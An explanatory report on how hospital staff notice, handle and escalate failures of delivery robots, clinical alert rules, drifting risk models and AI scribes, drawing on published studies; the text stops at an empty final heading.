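# How health-care staff detect, handle and report failures of robots and AI tools

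## Care robots, AI tools and the ways they fail

Hospitals and care homes use robots to carry supplies, keep residents company and help move patients. They also use artificial intelligence (AI) software to warn of worsening illness, write up consultations and check prescriptions. Any of these systems can malfunction, meaning that it does not do what it was installed to do, whether through a fault, a bad setting or a wrong output. Nurses, doctors, porters and care assistants are usually closest to a malfunction. The patient's safety then depends on whether they notice it and what they do next, and the safety of later patients depends on whether they tell someone who can fix it. Research on the subject comes from robotics, medical informatics and patient safety, which use different terms.

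### The machines and their jobs

Delivery robots carry medicines, meals, linen and blood samples between wards, pharmacies and laboratories. One US model is Moxi, from the Texas company Diligent Robotics. In February 2026, CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* described a Moxi at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles that collected laboratory samples, dropped off toiletries and called the elevator itself. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024), a review of 40 studies of robots and hospital staff, groups delivery robots with cleaning robots as service robots.

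Social robots offer conversation, games or exercise, mostly to older people and children, and some imitate pets. A telepresence robot is a screen and speakers on a mobile base that let a distant doctor or relative talk with a patient. Patient-moving robots help staff turn or reposition someone in bed. *When Robots Fail* (2022), a study of Berlin care workers, points out that nurse and robot do this job together, which takes a great deal of coordination. A fault during the movement could injure the patient directly, which a late delivery of linen is much less likely to do.

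Most of the software is clinical decision support, which gives staff alerts, reminders or risk scores about a patient. A risk alert uses data from the patient's record to estimate, for example, the chance of deterioration in the next few hours, and notifies staff when the estimate crosses a threshold. A medication monitor checks prescriptions for dangerous doses or combinations. Fall-detection software analyses video from a camera and alerts staff when a movement looks like a fall. Two newer kinds of tool produce text. An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and a message-drafting tool proposes replies to patients' questions for a clinician to edit and send.

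### How widely staff use them

AI tools are much more widely used than care robots. In 2024, 71% of US acute care hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023, according to the US health department's Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP, 2025). Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 92% used it to predict how inpatients' illnesses would progress (Healthcare Brew, *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing*, 2025).

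AI scribes came later and spread quickly. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* covers a study of more than 6,500 US hospitals, 42.4% of which used Epic's records software. By June 2025, 62.6% of those Epic hospitals had an AI scribe, so at least a quarter of all the hospitals in the study had one.

Surveys of individual clinicians give a rougher picture because they rely on self-report and ask different questions. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run in January and February, 72% of physicians had at least one AI tool in their practice. Only 28% had one for visit notes, charts or billing codes, and 19% had one for draft replies to patients, up from 9% in 2024. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that by November, more than half of the US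 physicians surveyed by Doximity, a professional network, said they used AI daily. Nurses use a different mix of tools. In an August 2026 poll of 202 nurses by the firm Black Book Research, 66% used predictive risk alerts and 51% used AI that drafts documentation, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*.

Some of this use is outside the hospital's control, because a hospital cannot monitor, repair or withdraw a tool it does not know its staff are using. TechTarget's *AI adoption in healthcare moves faster than readiness* summarises a Philips survey of 202 US health professionals in early 2026. In the survey, 44% used AI to spot dangerous drug combinations, and 72% turned to personal AI tools when their employer's fell short.

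Robots remain much rarer than AI software. Diligent Robotics told CBS News that 25 US hospitals had its Moxi robots. Barcelona has placed 600 social robots in private homes and care centres, according to TechRider's *Roboți dansatori oferă companie vârstnicilor din Barcelona*. Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues (2023), in *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, searched the literature up to January 2022 and found that only 16% of the nursing robots were in practical use, with the rest still in development or testing. That figure is nearly five years old, but the gap is large enough that a hospital nurse in 2026 is far more likely to encounter a faulty software alert than a faulty robot.

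### What counts as a failure

*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, gives the standard account of robot failure. It adopts an earlier definition by the roboticist Brooks, in which a failure is a degraded state where a system's behaviour or service departs from "the ideal, normal, or correct functionality". It also distinguishes a failure from its causes. A fault is anything that puts the system into a bad internal state, an error is that state, and the failure is the resulting departure from correct service. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives an example in which too much light reaches a robot's camera (the fault), the software does not detect a white glue bottle (the error), and the bottle is missing from the list of objects that the robot presents to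 its user (the failure).

The definition includes perceived failures as well as actual ones, because people often read intentional but unexpected behaviour as a mistake. When Diligent Robotics (2026) announced a new version of Moxi, its chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said that the first generation "often had to move conservatively" among people, doors and carts. A nurse who watches a robot hesitate in a corridor cannot easily tell whether it is moving cautiously by design or malfunctioning. Stedtler and colleagues, in *Helping or watching it happen*, use "error" and "failure" interchangeably, largely because people who deal with a robot have to infer causes from what it visibly does.

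Honig and Oron-Gilad divide failures into two broad types:

- **Technical failures** come from hardware or software. The software branch covers bad design, communication failures (data that arrive late, wrong or not at all) and processing failures (a crash, faulty logic, or an event that never triggers).
- **Interaction failures** come from uncertainty in dealing with the environment, other machines or people. They include breaches of social norms, such as a robot looking away from the person it is addressing, and human errors, such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting to switch the robot off.

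This scheme was designed for robots, but its software branch also fits clinical software well. A laboratory result that never reaches a risk score counts as a communication failure, and a clinical alert that has stopped firing counts as an event that never triggers.

The two types are not always easy to separate. Förster and colleagues argue in *Working with Troubles and Failures in Conversation Between Humans and Robots* that both parties to a conversation produce its success or breakdown, so attributing either outcome to the machine or the human alone can be artificial. The same difficulty arises when a nurse picks the wrong ward from a badly designed menu. The hospital may record this as "user error" and not fix the menu.

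Almost all of the 52 studies behind the scheme examined technical failures, and none focused on human errors. All but one dealt with failures that happened while a person was interacting with the robot, so the review offers little evidence about robots that fail unattended.

### Silent, intermittent and working as designed

A delivery robot that blocks the nurses' station is a visible failure. A silent failure gives staff no sign, as when an alert never fires. The same failure can be silent to a nurse, whose screen looks normal, but visible to an analyst who counts last month's alerts and finds none.

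A failure, silent or not, can be intermittent, meaning that the same task sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. An AI scribe may record a drug allergy correctly in one note and leave it out of the next. Intermittent failures are hard to report convincingly because the machine may well work when the technician comes to look. They can also be frequent. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite evidence that robots in field environments often run for only a few hours between failures.

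A tool can also fail when nothing is broken. A risk score can run exactly as its developers designed it, so that an engineer inspecting the server finds no fault, and still give the wrong answer about a patient. The error is a false alarm if the score warns of a problem that isn't there, and a missed alarm if it gives no warning of a real one. Its accuracy may also decline gradually as patients, records or medical practice change, which is known as performance drift.

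An invented example shows why staff have trouble noticing drift. Suppose that an alert covers 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorate. It fires for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the 950 who stay well, and the hospital may have accepted this rate of error when it bought the tool. If the alert then drifts until it catches only 30 of the 50, the number of missed cases doubles from 10 to 20. A nurse who looked after 20 of the 1,000 patients would see, on average, 0.2 missed cases before the change and 0.4 after it, and so would most likely see none in either period. Only a count over many patients would reveal the decline.

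### From failure to repair

To resolve a malfunction safely, staff have to notice that something is wrong and attribute it to the machine, protect the patient, and escalate the problem, which means passing it to a person with the authority or skill to fix the tool or stop its use. Someone then has to repair or withdraw the machine. The order can vary, and a good nurse will often protect the patient before knowing the cause.

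Honig and Oron-Gilad describe the part of this sequence that happens in one person's head. Their model, adapted from research on how people process warnings, runs from attention through comprehension, beliefs and motivation to a decision and an act. A bottleneck at any stage can hold up the later ones. In a hospital, the sequence involves more people, shifts and departments, so it can stop in more places.

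Two hypothetical cases illustrate how these systems can fail. At two in the morning, a nurse puts an urgent blood sample into a delivery robot. The robot stops in a service passage because builders have put up a partition that is not on its map. In another hospital, the laboratory renames a blood test. The software that calculates patients' risk of deterioration can no longer find the result and fills in a normal value, so a seriously ill patient gets a low risk score.

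**Noticing.** Ward staff saw the robot leave and laboratory staff are not expecting it, so an hour can pass before anyone asks where it is. Honig and Oron-Gilad list lack of supervision among the reasons why people overlook even obvious changes in a robot's behaviour. An error in the score is harder to notice because a low number looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Honig and Oron-Gilad use missing data as their example of a problem with no obvious symptoms. The only clue may be that the patient is sweating and breathing fast.

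Staff who notice a failure may blame the wrong cause. When the nurse telephones the laboratory and learns that it has no sample, the nurse suspects that the laboratory has mislaid it, while laboratory staff suspect that the ward never sent it. In the other hospital, a nurse who sees that the score doesn't match the patient may doubt their own judgement before they doubt the software. Research cited by Honig and Oron-Gilad found that even trained roboticists often cannot connect a symptom to its cause. Showing people the machine's input can help. *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (Giuliani, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Rudaz and Licoppe in which people often saw a robot's action as a problem only after reading a transcript of what it had heard. A score that listed its inputs and marked the missing test might likewise lead the nurse to question it.

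**Protecting the patient.** The safe course is to draw the blood again and carry it by hand or, in the other case, to call a doctor whatever the score. But a second blood draw hurts and takes time, so the nurse may wait another half hour for the robot. The doctor may ask for the score over the phone and decide to come later because it is low.

**Escalation.** Suppose both patients get timely care, the urgency has passed and the shift is ending. A porter finds the robot at five o'clock and pushes it back to its charger. The nurse with the misleading score could tell the ward manager, the computer help desk or the team that runs the software, but may not know which is responsible. Honig and Oron-Gilad note that people who cannot fix a failure themselves still need enough motivation to tell someone who can.

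**Repair or withdrawal.** A technician restarts the robot, sends it down a different corridor in daylight, finds nothing wrong and closes the ticket, although the partition is still missing from the robot's map. In the other hospital, the software team reconnects the renamed test within a day, but nobody looks for the patients who had falsely low scores while it was disconnected, or checks whether other tools use the same test.

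### Automation bias, override and workaround

The doctor who took comfort from the low score showed automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own observations. It can lead staff to act on a false alarm, or to do nothing because no alarm came. Knowing that a machine is unreliable may not be enough to prevent it. In the evacuation experiments that Honig and Oron-Gilad review, the vast majority of participants followed a robot's directions even though it had behaved erroneously. In another experiment they review, people trusted a robot less when it behaved erratically but were no less willing to carry out its requests. The participants were not clinicians at work, so the results show that the tendency exists but not how strong it is on a ward.

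An override is a staff member's decision to reject or ignore what a tool advises. It can be correct, as when the tool raises a false alarm, or a mistake, as when the alarm is real. In a Black Book poll reported by TechTarget, only 38% of nurses felt safe overriding AI. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some staff see a professional risk in disagreeing with the software even when they think it is wrong.

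A workaround is an informal way of getting a task done despite a failure, usually without reporting the failure. Unlike an override, which concerns a single piece of advice, a workaround can become the ward's normal practice, as when night staff stop giving urgent samples to the robot. In the same poll, 49% of nurses used workarounds to reduce alerts. Workarounds may protect patients well enough, but they hide the problem from the people who could correct it.

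If the nurse replaced the lost blood sample in time, the loss was a near miss, an error that could have harmed a patient but was caught or did no harm. If the delay had injured the patient, the hospital might have filed an adverse event report, which is a formal report of harm or malfunction to a regulator, manufacturer or safety body. Unless the nurse or the porter reports the loss, the only record of it will be an unfinished trip in the robot's log.

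## System logs: clinical alerts that stopped working unnoticed

Hospital records systems keep logs, as delivery robots do. Each time an alert appears on a clinician's screen, the system stores the date, the rule that triggered the alert, and any comment the clinician typed when dismissing it. Most published studies that use these logs to find silent failures concern simple rules, such as one that suggests a blood test for patients who have taken a certain drug for a year without being tested. These rules don't use machine learning, but many AI risk scores rely on the same kinds of coded data, so a change to those codes can break them too.

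### Four malfunctions at a Boston hospital

The best-documented cases are four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces them through logs, source code and interviews.

One failed alert reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can disturb the thyroid, for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still checked for 40. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so their reminders still appeared. Patients who started the drug after the change got no reminders, but none would have been due for a year. The error therefore had no visible effect at first, and then the number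 of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 the lead researcher, Adam Wright, happened to choose this alert for a demonstration of the system, and it did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day, more than three years after it broke.

That accident led the team to chart how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired, and one chart immediately looked odd. State law requires regular lead testing, but the reminder to test two-year-olds had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011. The reminders for children aged one, three and four had kept firing throughout.

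The cause was hard to find because the change log, which staff filled in by hand, had no entry for this rule since 2006, and a software fault had corrupted the automatic audit log. The team eventually had backup tapes restored from before and after the failure. They found that someone had added two conditions to the rule, one on gender and one on smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The software treated both conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Wright and colleagues suspect that an analyst opened the wrong rule. Someone later removed the conditions, again without logging the change, so it is unclear whether anyone had noticed that the alert was missing.

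The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once. After a routine software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Across the hospital, the system fired about 1.24 million alerts, compared with the 381,000 the researchers would have expected. In the other case, an outside service that sorted drugs into classes developed a database problem after a server restart and classified no drug as an antiplatelet (a drug, such as aspirin, that helps prevent clots). An alert then recommended an antiplatelet for every patient with coronary artery disease, including those already taking one. Users reported this quickly, but technical staff needed weeks to find the cause.

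The researchers estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a trend line to each alert's normal periods, allowing for growth over time and quiet weekends. They then compared the projected count with the actual one. The amiodarone alert fired 23,519 times while it was faulty, 29% fewer than the projected 33,293. The lead alert fired an estimated 176,708 fewer times than projected over 850 days.

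### How common these failures are

In the same study, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds had them at least yearly. They most often named software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields as causes, with 18 mentions each. Twenty-four of the 29 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, while only six had found any by reviewing reports on how their alerts were performing. None was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so their answers show that Boston was not unusual but can't be used to estimate a national rate.

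In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) later gathered a larger set of 68 cases from 14 US sites and classified each one along four axes.

| Axis | Categories, with number of cases |
|---|---|
| Cause | Error in building the rule (14); error in designing it (11); new code or term missing from the rule (10); defect in the records software (10); transfer between computing environments (7); change in the values a code can take (6); other (10) |
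| Discovery | User report (37); review of firing counts (17); review of override reasons (5); testing (5); other (4) |
| Start | From first use (37); later (31) |
| Effect | Fired when it should not (33); did not fire when it should (18); fired correctly but with the wrong text or advice (14); slowed the records system (3) |

A design error is a gap in the specification, as when a specialist lists one type of heparin but forgets another. A build error occurs when the analyst enters a correct specification wrongly, for example by typing a minimum age of 10 instead of 16. Transfer errors occur because hospitals usually write and test rules on separate copies of the records system before moving them to the live one, and a rule can arrive there without the list of drugs it depends on.

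Most of these cases came from interviews with 92 people at five organisations, who could describe only the malfunctions they knew about. The researchers found others by searching the logs. The finding that user reports account for just over half of malfunctions therefore applies only to known ones, and missing alerts probably make up more than 18 in 68 of all malfunctions.

### Why missing alerts go unreported

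False alarms are easy to notice because they appear on the screen. A doctor who sees a mammogram reminder for a baby boy can recognise the mistake without understanding the software, and has a reason to complain because the reminder will appear again the next day. Many colleagues see the same error on the same day.

To notice a missing alert, a doctor has to know that the rule exists, realise that this patient meets its conditions, and remember that nothing appeared. A doctor with all that in mind has probably already ordered the test the alert would have suggested. An alert may also be absent for a normal reason, since a working reminder disappears once the patient has had the test. In the 2018 collection, users were much more likely to report wrong alerts than missing ones. At one hospital in that study, a connection fault cut off advice on imaging orders for four days. The alert had been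 firing more than 1,000 times a day, but nobody complained when it stopped, and the failure was found by automated monitoring.

Two alerts that fired too often stayed live for very different lengths of time. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert about a rare drug interaction with anaesthesia. Staff had temporarily set it to fire for every adult so they could take a screenshot for a training document, and that version went live by accident. Within minutes of clinics opening, users were clicking the feedback link inside the alert. The hospital fixed it within four hours, but by then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters instead of the usual one or two a day. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes another alert that fired 1,866 times in five days. Clinicians dismissed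 it 91% of the time, and the hospital withdrew it within ten days.

During their 2016 investigation, Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions that safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

### Finding a failure in the firing counts

To find silent failures, an analyst first counts how often each alert fired per week or month and plots the counts on a control chart, a graph with a line at the average and limits on either side. For counts of independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. An alert that averages 100 firings a month therefore has a standard deviation of about 10, so limits set at three standard deviations fall at 70 and 130.

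Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, applied four tests to such charts at a 576-bed hospital in Oregon. A chart counted as abnormal if it had any of the following:

- one point more than three standard deviations from the average
- two out of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations away, on the same side
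- eight or more consecutive points on the same side of the average
- six or more values rising or falling steadily

The later tests catch smaller changes. In the example above, a single month with 85 firings would be unremarkable, but eight such months in a row would fail the third test.

An abnormal chart shows only that the alert count changed, so the investigator then has to establish whether the alert should have kept firing as before. Kassakian and colleagues checked when someone had last edited the rule, read the analysts' work notes and the hospital's notices of software changes, and talked to pharmacists and clinical departments. A drop was expected if a clinic had stopped seeing the kind of patient the alert was for, but it resulted from a malfunction if the laboratory had changed a test code that the rule relied on.

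Their study covered 226 alerts over five years, or about 8,300 alert-months (one alert active for one month). An expert who inspected every chart by eye picked out 21 candidate anomalies. Four were malfunctions and eight were expected changes. The other nine remained unexplained, partly because the anomalies were up to five years old and each edit to a rule had overwritten the previous version.

Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions before. A reminder to give flu vaccine before discharge stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave both times. An alert for missing height measurements, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped when the hospital retired the clinic's entry in its billing and scheduling system. Routine maintenance of the drug list let doctors order the blood thinner enoxaparin without triggering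 a safety prompt. The fourth alert, about antiplatelet drugs, began firing at least twice as often on the day someone edited it, and nobody could work out why. From these results, Kassakian and colleagues estimated that a hospital with more than 200 alerts would probably find one or two malfunctions a year.

Control charts worked for only 154 of the alerts, because the others had no stable baseline. Among those 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 anomalies that the expert had seen, which gives the study's sensitivity of 95%. But that figure measures agreement with the expert, and many of the expert's anomalies were not malfunctions. The charts also flagged 44 alerts that the expert had considered normal. They detected three of the four confirmed malfunctions and missed the one in the flu reminder, because its seasonal pattern did not suit the method.

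A sudden change in how often an alert fires can have a cause outside the software. In more recent work at the Mayo Clinic in the US, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians' work, as described in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. One alert, which warned that a patient was not under the right infection precautions, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with clinical staff suggested that a change in hospital policy was the cause, because the rise came at about the time that Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19.

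### What staff type when they dismiss an alert

Counting how often alerts fire is a poor way to find rules that were wrong from the start, because such a rule can fire at a steady rate for years. Of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 collection, 37 had been present from the start. Override comments are another way to find these rules, because many records systems let clinicians type a reason for dismissing an alert.

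A student researcher in Boston discovered by chance that users' comments on alerts could help identify faulty ones, after noticing how angry some of the comments were. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then reviewed the 120 rules with at least ten comments each. They read up to 50 comments per rule and checked the complaints against patients' charts. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as improvable, together 27% of all the rules active in the system. One alert recommended beta blockers for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the rule left out that drug's class. "He is on beta blocker!" wrote one user, and another typed "you are stupid". A second rule warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled sample) where the rule expected a number. Correcting this rule cut its weekly alerts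 from 977 to 474.

Comments can also help diagnose the fault. Several doctors objected that a reminder to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, was appearing for patients who only used it as eye drops. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions caused by confusion over how a patient takes a drug. Some triggered false alerts, and others prevented alerts that should have appeared.

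Reading every comment takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested ways of putting the most suspect rules first. Ranking rules by how often users commented did worse than a random order. When they ranked rules using a simple list of words and punctuation that suggest irritation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty or could be improved, compared with about 12 in a random order. A trained text classifier found 17, too small a gain to justify the extra work. The hospital group now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the irritated ones highlighted.

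In the 27% figure, a rule counted as broken if a single alert contradicted its stated logic, even if the rule was nearly always right. The figure is also a minimum, because rules with few comments were not reviewed. *A Two-Phase Framework Leveraging User Feedback and Systemic Validation* (2025), a two-year study of a commercial system in 14 Canadian hospitals, found a malfunction rate below 2%, with more malfunctions while hospitals were installing or upgrading their records systems. The two results probably differ more because of what each team counted than because of the quality of the software.

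Comment review also depends on what people write. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) found free text on fewer than 0.5% of overrides in two Saudi hospitals, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". Some American clinicians use the comment box for messages that the intended reader never receives. Rubins and colleagues found notes apparently meant for MRI staff about whether a patient's implant was safe to scan. An alert that never appears has no comment box, so comment review is almost useless for finding a rule that has completely stopped firing.

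### When a machine-learned alert drifts

Machine-learned alerts can fail in all of these ways, and some of the failures are harder to detect. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 systems in hospital use. The typical system used 36 variables, and ten of the 12 used laboratory results. A simple rule that loses its input may stop producing alerts, which leaves a gap in the log. Three of the 12 systems instead replaced a missing value with the median from their training data, and one used a preset normal value. Such systems keep producing scores when an input is lost, and the number of alerts may barely change.

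A model's performance can drift even when its connections are working. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), which used records of Polish intensive care patients from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In level drift, a model still ranks patients in roughly the right order, but its predicted risks become too high or too low overall, and resetting the baseline corrects them. In structural drift, the relationships between the predictors and the outcome have changed enough that developers have to re-estimate the whole model. The Polish model showed level drift, since it still separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients but came to overpredict deaths. An alert that fires above a fixed threshold will give more false alarms if predicted risks are too high and miss more high-risk patients if they are too low.

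Regular retraining can limit a model's loss of accuracy over time. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) simulated several years of use of a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. The model's predicted risks differed from the observed rates by an average of about 3 percentage points with weekly retraining and about 5 points without retraining.

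Neither study followed a live alert on a ward, and few studies have. According to van der Vegt and colleagues, an earlier review of 14 deployed deterioration systems found only one with published accuracy figures from after its introduction. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026), an appraisal of models for antibiotic resistance, found only one study that had measured drift as it happened, and that study detected drift. Drift is a well-established risk, but nobody knows how many of the alerts now running in hospitals have drifted, or how far.

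Staff are unlikely to notice that an alert has got worse, even if the decline is steeper than in the earlier example of drift and each nurse sees more true cases. Suppose an alert's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, falls from 90% to 60%. A nurse who looks after four true cases a month would then expect 1.6 misses a month instead of 0.4. If misses are independent, the nurse would see at most one miss in 95% of months before the fall and in 48% of months after it, so a month with the worse alert could easily look normal. In a hospital with 200 true cases a month, expected misses would rise from 20 to 80, far outside the usual variation of about four either way.

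The nurse's position is worse than this, because a miss is recognised only if someone learns that the patient had the condition. The patient may deteriorate on the next shift or another ward, or go home undiagnosed. If the nurse hears about one miss in four, the known misses rise from 0.1 to 0.4 a month, so even after the fall the nurse hears of none in about two months out of three. The hospital's known misses rise from 5 to 20 a month, which is still a clear signal, provided that somebody collects them.

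Counting how often the alert fires may not reveal the change either. If the alert also produces 1,000 false alarms a month, its total falls from 1,180 to 1,120, well within the control limits. A long run of low months might eventually reveal the drop, unless false alarms rose enough to offset it. To measure missed alarms directly, a hospital has to compare the alerts with patient outcomes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that this outcome data may not be readily available and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment for routine monitoring. US and European regulators encourage hospitals to watch for drift but do not specify how.

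### From missing alerts to harmed patients

The number of patients affected can be much smaller than the number of missing alerts. The Boston software regenerated the lead reminder whenever a new user opened a child's chart or someone edited the chart, so one child could account for several of the 176,708 missing alerts in a single visit. Many paediatricians probably ordered a lead test without the reminder. To find out how many children went untested, an investigator would have to match the alert log to laboratory records, and then, to find harm, identify children whose lead poisoning doctors caught late because the reminder was missing. Wright and colleagues reported no such follow-up.

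The harm from false alarms is also hard to trace. A log records that a doctor dismissed an alert, but not whether the doctor read it first, or whether a month of false reminders had made the doctor quicker to dismiss a correct one. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a nurse would trust their own judgement over a wrong prediction, because logs don't record that either.

Wright and colleagues considered adding an axis for the clinical impact of each malfunction to their 2018 classification, but had to leave it out because they had too little information on what had happened to the patients.

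## Audits of AI scribes and drafting tools: errors that vary from one output to the next

An AI scribe that omits a drug allergy still produces a note that looks complete. The log shows only that a note exists, with no gap like the one a broken alert rule leaves. To find the omission, someone has to compare the note with what people said in the room. Researchers have made this comparison for several scribes since 2025, and others have run one case through a model many times to see how much the text changes.

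### Why one conversation can give different notes

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how an AI scribe builds a note in stages. A microphone captures the sound, and speech-recognition software converts it into a probable sequence of words. Further software may label each stretch of speech as the doctor's, the patient's or a relative's. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then turns the transcript into a note. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so a misheard drug name can end up in a grammatical sentence.

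The model writes the note one word or word fragment at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next one. Models often choose partly at random among the likely candidates, so two runs on the same transcript can diverge early and go on to include different facts. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely candidate, but the output can still vary. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes five identical trials of models that find names and other identifying details in clinical notes. Results varied even though the temperature was zero for every model that accepted that setting, and the researchers attributed this to the cloud provider's infrastructure.

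Because the model produces likely wording, a draft reads well even where it doesn't match the consultation, and nothing in the text marks the error. Kuhn warns that such polished text can lead clinicians to check it less carefully.

### Running the same case many times

The US Food and Drug Administration defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements under the same conditions. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* applies this definition to language models by comparing the same model's repeated answers to the same clinical case, with the same instructions and settings.

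In an early test, Kernberg and colleagues (*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, 2024) had the model, which is now obsolete, write three notes for each of 14 cases. The number and type of errors differed between notes on the same case, and for some cases the length varied by nearly 50%. Carandang, Araña and colleagues (*Are LLMs reliable?*, 2025) ran 112 role-played consultations through 12 models ten times each, with the temperature at zero. Three models typically gave the same note all ten times, while three others, including ChatGPT-4o, typically gave ten different notes. Similarity of meaning was above 96% for every model, which the researchers took as evidence of stability. But their measure scores the overall closeness of two texts, so two long notes would probably still score very high if their only difference was that one said "allergic to penicillin"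 and the other "no known allergies".

In *Stochastic Incompleteness*, Laxman (2026) had eight models each summarise one heart-attack case 50 times and checked every summary for 16 key facts. Four models included 83–92% of the facts, with little variation. Llama 4 Scout mentioned the blocked coronary artery in only 22% of its summaries, although it identified the blockage when asked directly. Every fact it included was correct, so a reader checking each sentence would have found no errors. The study has one author and covers one case, so it is weak evidence of how often commercial scribes behave this way.

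Newer models' answers still vary from one run to the next. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' health questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times each. When the same model answered a question twice in the same way, the two answers shared on average about 62–66% of all the clinical concepts that either one added to the question. Two answers with seven such concepts each would have five or six in common. Answering an open question leaves more room for variation than summarising a transcript, so a scribe's notes may well agree more closely.

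Average scores can hide this variation. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), most models' scores for supporting clinical claims with quotations changed by only a few points across three rounds. A hospital could see the same average error rate every month while the errors affected different facts and patients.

A consultation normally produces one draft, so staff rarely see the variation, but the variation makes it harder for a technician to reproduce a reported error. If a scribe omits a certain allergy in 5% of runs, for example, a single rerun would include the allergy 95% of the time, and the technician would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission. If the product doesn't keep the audio, the technician can't rerun the case.

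### Four kinds of error in a note

Suppose a nurse changes a patient's dressing while the patient's daughter is in the room, and an AI scribe drafts the note. The draft could describe the wound as clean although nobody commented on it (invented content), or leave out the patient's new pain (omission). It could also record the daughter's penicillin allergy as the patient's (wrong attribution), or list a drain as still in place although the nurse said it had come out that morning (outdated fact).

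Auditors have found examples of each kind of error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone consultation in which the clinician said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note contained a physical-examination section describing the rash. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) lists a draft that left out the weight loss, fatigue and medication change a patient had reported. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) described a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. They also said that drafts could keep an earlier version of the patient's story unless someone explicitly restated the correction. In one such case from *One note in three*, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately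 changed it to a wrist brace, but the note read "Thumb spica applied".

Omissions in an AI scribe's note are harder to catch than invented content, which is visible on the page. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that the clinician has to notice that something is missing and reconstruct it from memory, which is part of the work the scribe was supposed to save.

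A second AI model is not yet a good substitute for that memory. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the Fox audit, found that AI checkers did little better than chance at detecting omissions, probably because missing text leaves nothing to examine. Checkers did better when made to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

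### What the audits found

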